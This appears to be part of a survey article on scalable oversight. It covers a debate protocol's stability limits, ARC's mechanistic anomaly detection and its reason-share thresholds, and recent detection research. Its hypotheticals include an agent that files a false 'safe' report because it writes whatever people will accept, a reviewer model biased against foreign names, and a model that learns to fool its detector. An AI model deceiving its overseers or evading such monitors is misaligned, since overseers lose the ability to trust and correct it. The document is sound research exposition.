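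The second condition is *stability*. If each subclaim's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that all have to hold is more fragile, with a ρ of 10, because the ten small risks can add up. With d = 3, an honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256 for the first argument and 1/10,000 for the second. The protocol saves a lot of work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

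The number of subclaims in a round, q, also has to be small because the computation Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The theory is still being revised. A new version in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The theorem assumes idealised players, so it doesn't establish that two language models trained this way would reach the equilibrium.

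The protocol is deliberately incomplete. It rejects arguments that depend on fragile steps because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones. A sound patch whose safety depends on a long, delicate proof would therefore get a lower grade than it would from a human who understood all the reasons. Debate also excludes any reason that an opponent can't turn into a dispute, such as a statistical pattern with no short description. A successful challenge shows that the output is bad, but not why the model produced it. To find out whether the agent lied, an overseer would need a separate debate, in which the opponent may have no better evidence than anyone else.

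### Whether the output arose for the usual reason

An overseer could also check whether the model's reasons were the usual ones without identifying what they were, as in the Alignment Research Center's *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but this method looks for unusual processing, which can occur even on an ordinary input.

Because the method doesn't name the reason, nobody has to decide what a diamond is. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond in the vault for a replica that matches it atom for atom. The case is anomalous whether or not the replica counts as the same diamond. The picture usually stays steady because a stable arrangement of atoms stays as it is, and that explanation doesn't apply when someone has replaced all the atoms.

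A model usually has many reasons for the same kind of output, and the training examples may include a few bad ones. ARC's proposal deals with this by setting a limit ε on the share of cases that bad reasons could account for. Suppose the coding agent's reports of "safe" in training arose as follows:

| Reason for writing "safe" | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| The code cleans all text from visitors | 70% |
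| The patch uses only a standard library | 25% |
| The edit is too small to affect security | 4.6% |
| The request already called the patch safe | 0.4% |

The overseer doesn't know what these reasons are, only that a formal explanation of the agent's behaviour has four parts of these sizes. If the overseer is confident that bad reasons account for at most 1% of cases, any set of parts covering at least 99% might be the complete set of good reasons. Only the smallest part can be left out of such a set. A new report is therefore suspect if it arose from the smallest part or from something not in the list. If ε were 5%, the overseer could also leave out the third part, and reports on harmless small edits would set off the alarm.

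False alarms of this kind are manageable, but it is harder to handle cases where the diamond stays on camera for a reason that is new but legitimate. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, it was always safe because it was left alone. When the system later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. ARC suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the training data, the two agree because the diamond is safe. A clever defence preserves this common cause, whereas a robber who rigs both sensors produces the same readings without it. A good enough explanation of why the sensors agree might distinguish the two cases, but ARC put the idea mostly aside until it had a better account of explanations.

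It can also be unclear whether an agent is acting for the same reason as before, because reasons can be described at different levels. Suppose an agent always writes whatever it expects people to accept. During training it therefore writes accurate reports, but one day it writes a false one. Its overall policy hasn't changed. ARC hopes that the mechanism behind its reports will have changed, because in training they varied with what the agent took to be true, and now they vary with its strategy. Whether that makes the false report anomalous depends on how finely the explanation divides the agent's processing. The same choice made it hard to say which reasons a network acts on.

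Anomaly detection meets less of the parity standard than the other approaches do. It can flag an output but not grade it, and it can only compare an output with others that people have already accepted. If a model that reviews patches marked down programmers with foreign names throughout training, that would be one of its usual reasons, so the detector would not flag it. An overseer who understood all the model's reasons would object.

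### Anomaly detection in 2026

Researchers have tried simple versions of the idea on trained models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly in one context and make known errors in another. Detectors based on the models' internal features separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none did so across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares a new output with trusted examples using influence functions, which estimate how far two cases depend on the same parameters. An output weakly linked to every trusted example is suspicious. Neither method needs a full explanation of the model, but both require someone to choose a measure of similarity.

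The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to a more basic problem. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal ARC set in 2025, which is to predict a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. This matters most for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random trials to see one case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with about three million trials in all. The explanations ARC has in mind may be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read, since only an algorithm has to use them.

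The results so far concern much simpler systems than language models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that outperforms random sampling on wide, simple layered networks, but these networks are untrained and have random weights. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan this work is meant to serve. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

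Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he puts the odds of finding such explanations with reasonable resources below 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still believes that explanations would let developers define training goals in terms of what causes a model's good results, which was the original point of anomaly detection. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

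The newer plan also needs a detector that classifies each output as catastrophic or not. ARC suggests building one from a team of language models that carefully investigate the output. It acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. The parity standard began with the same problem of an overseer having to judge the work of a more capable system.
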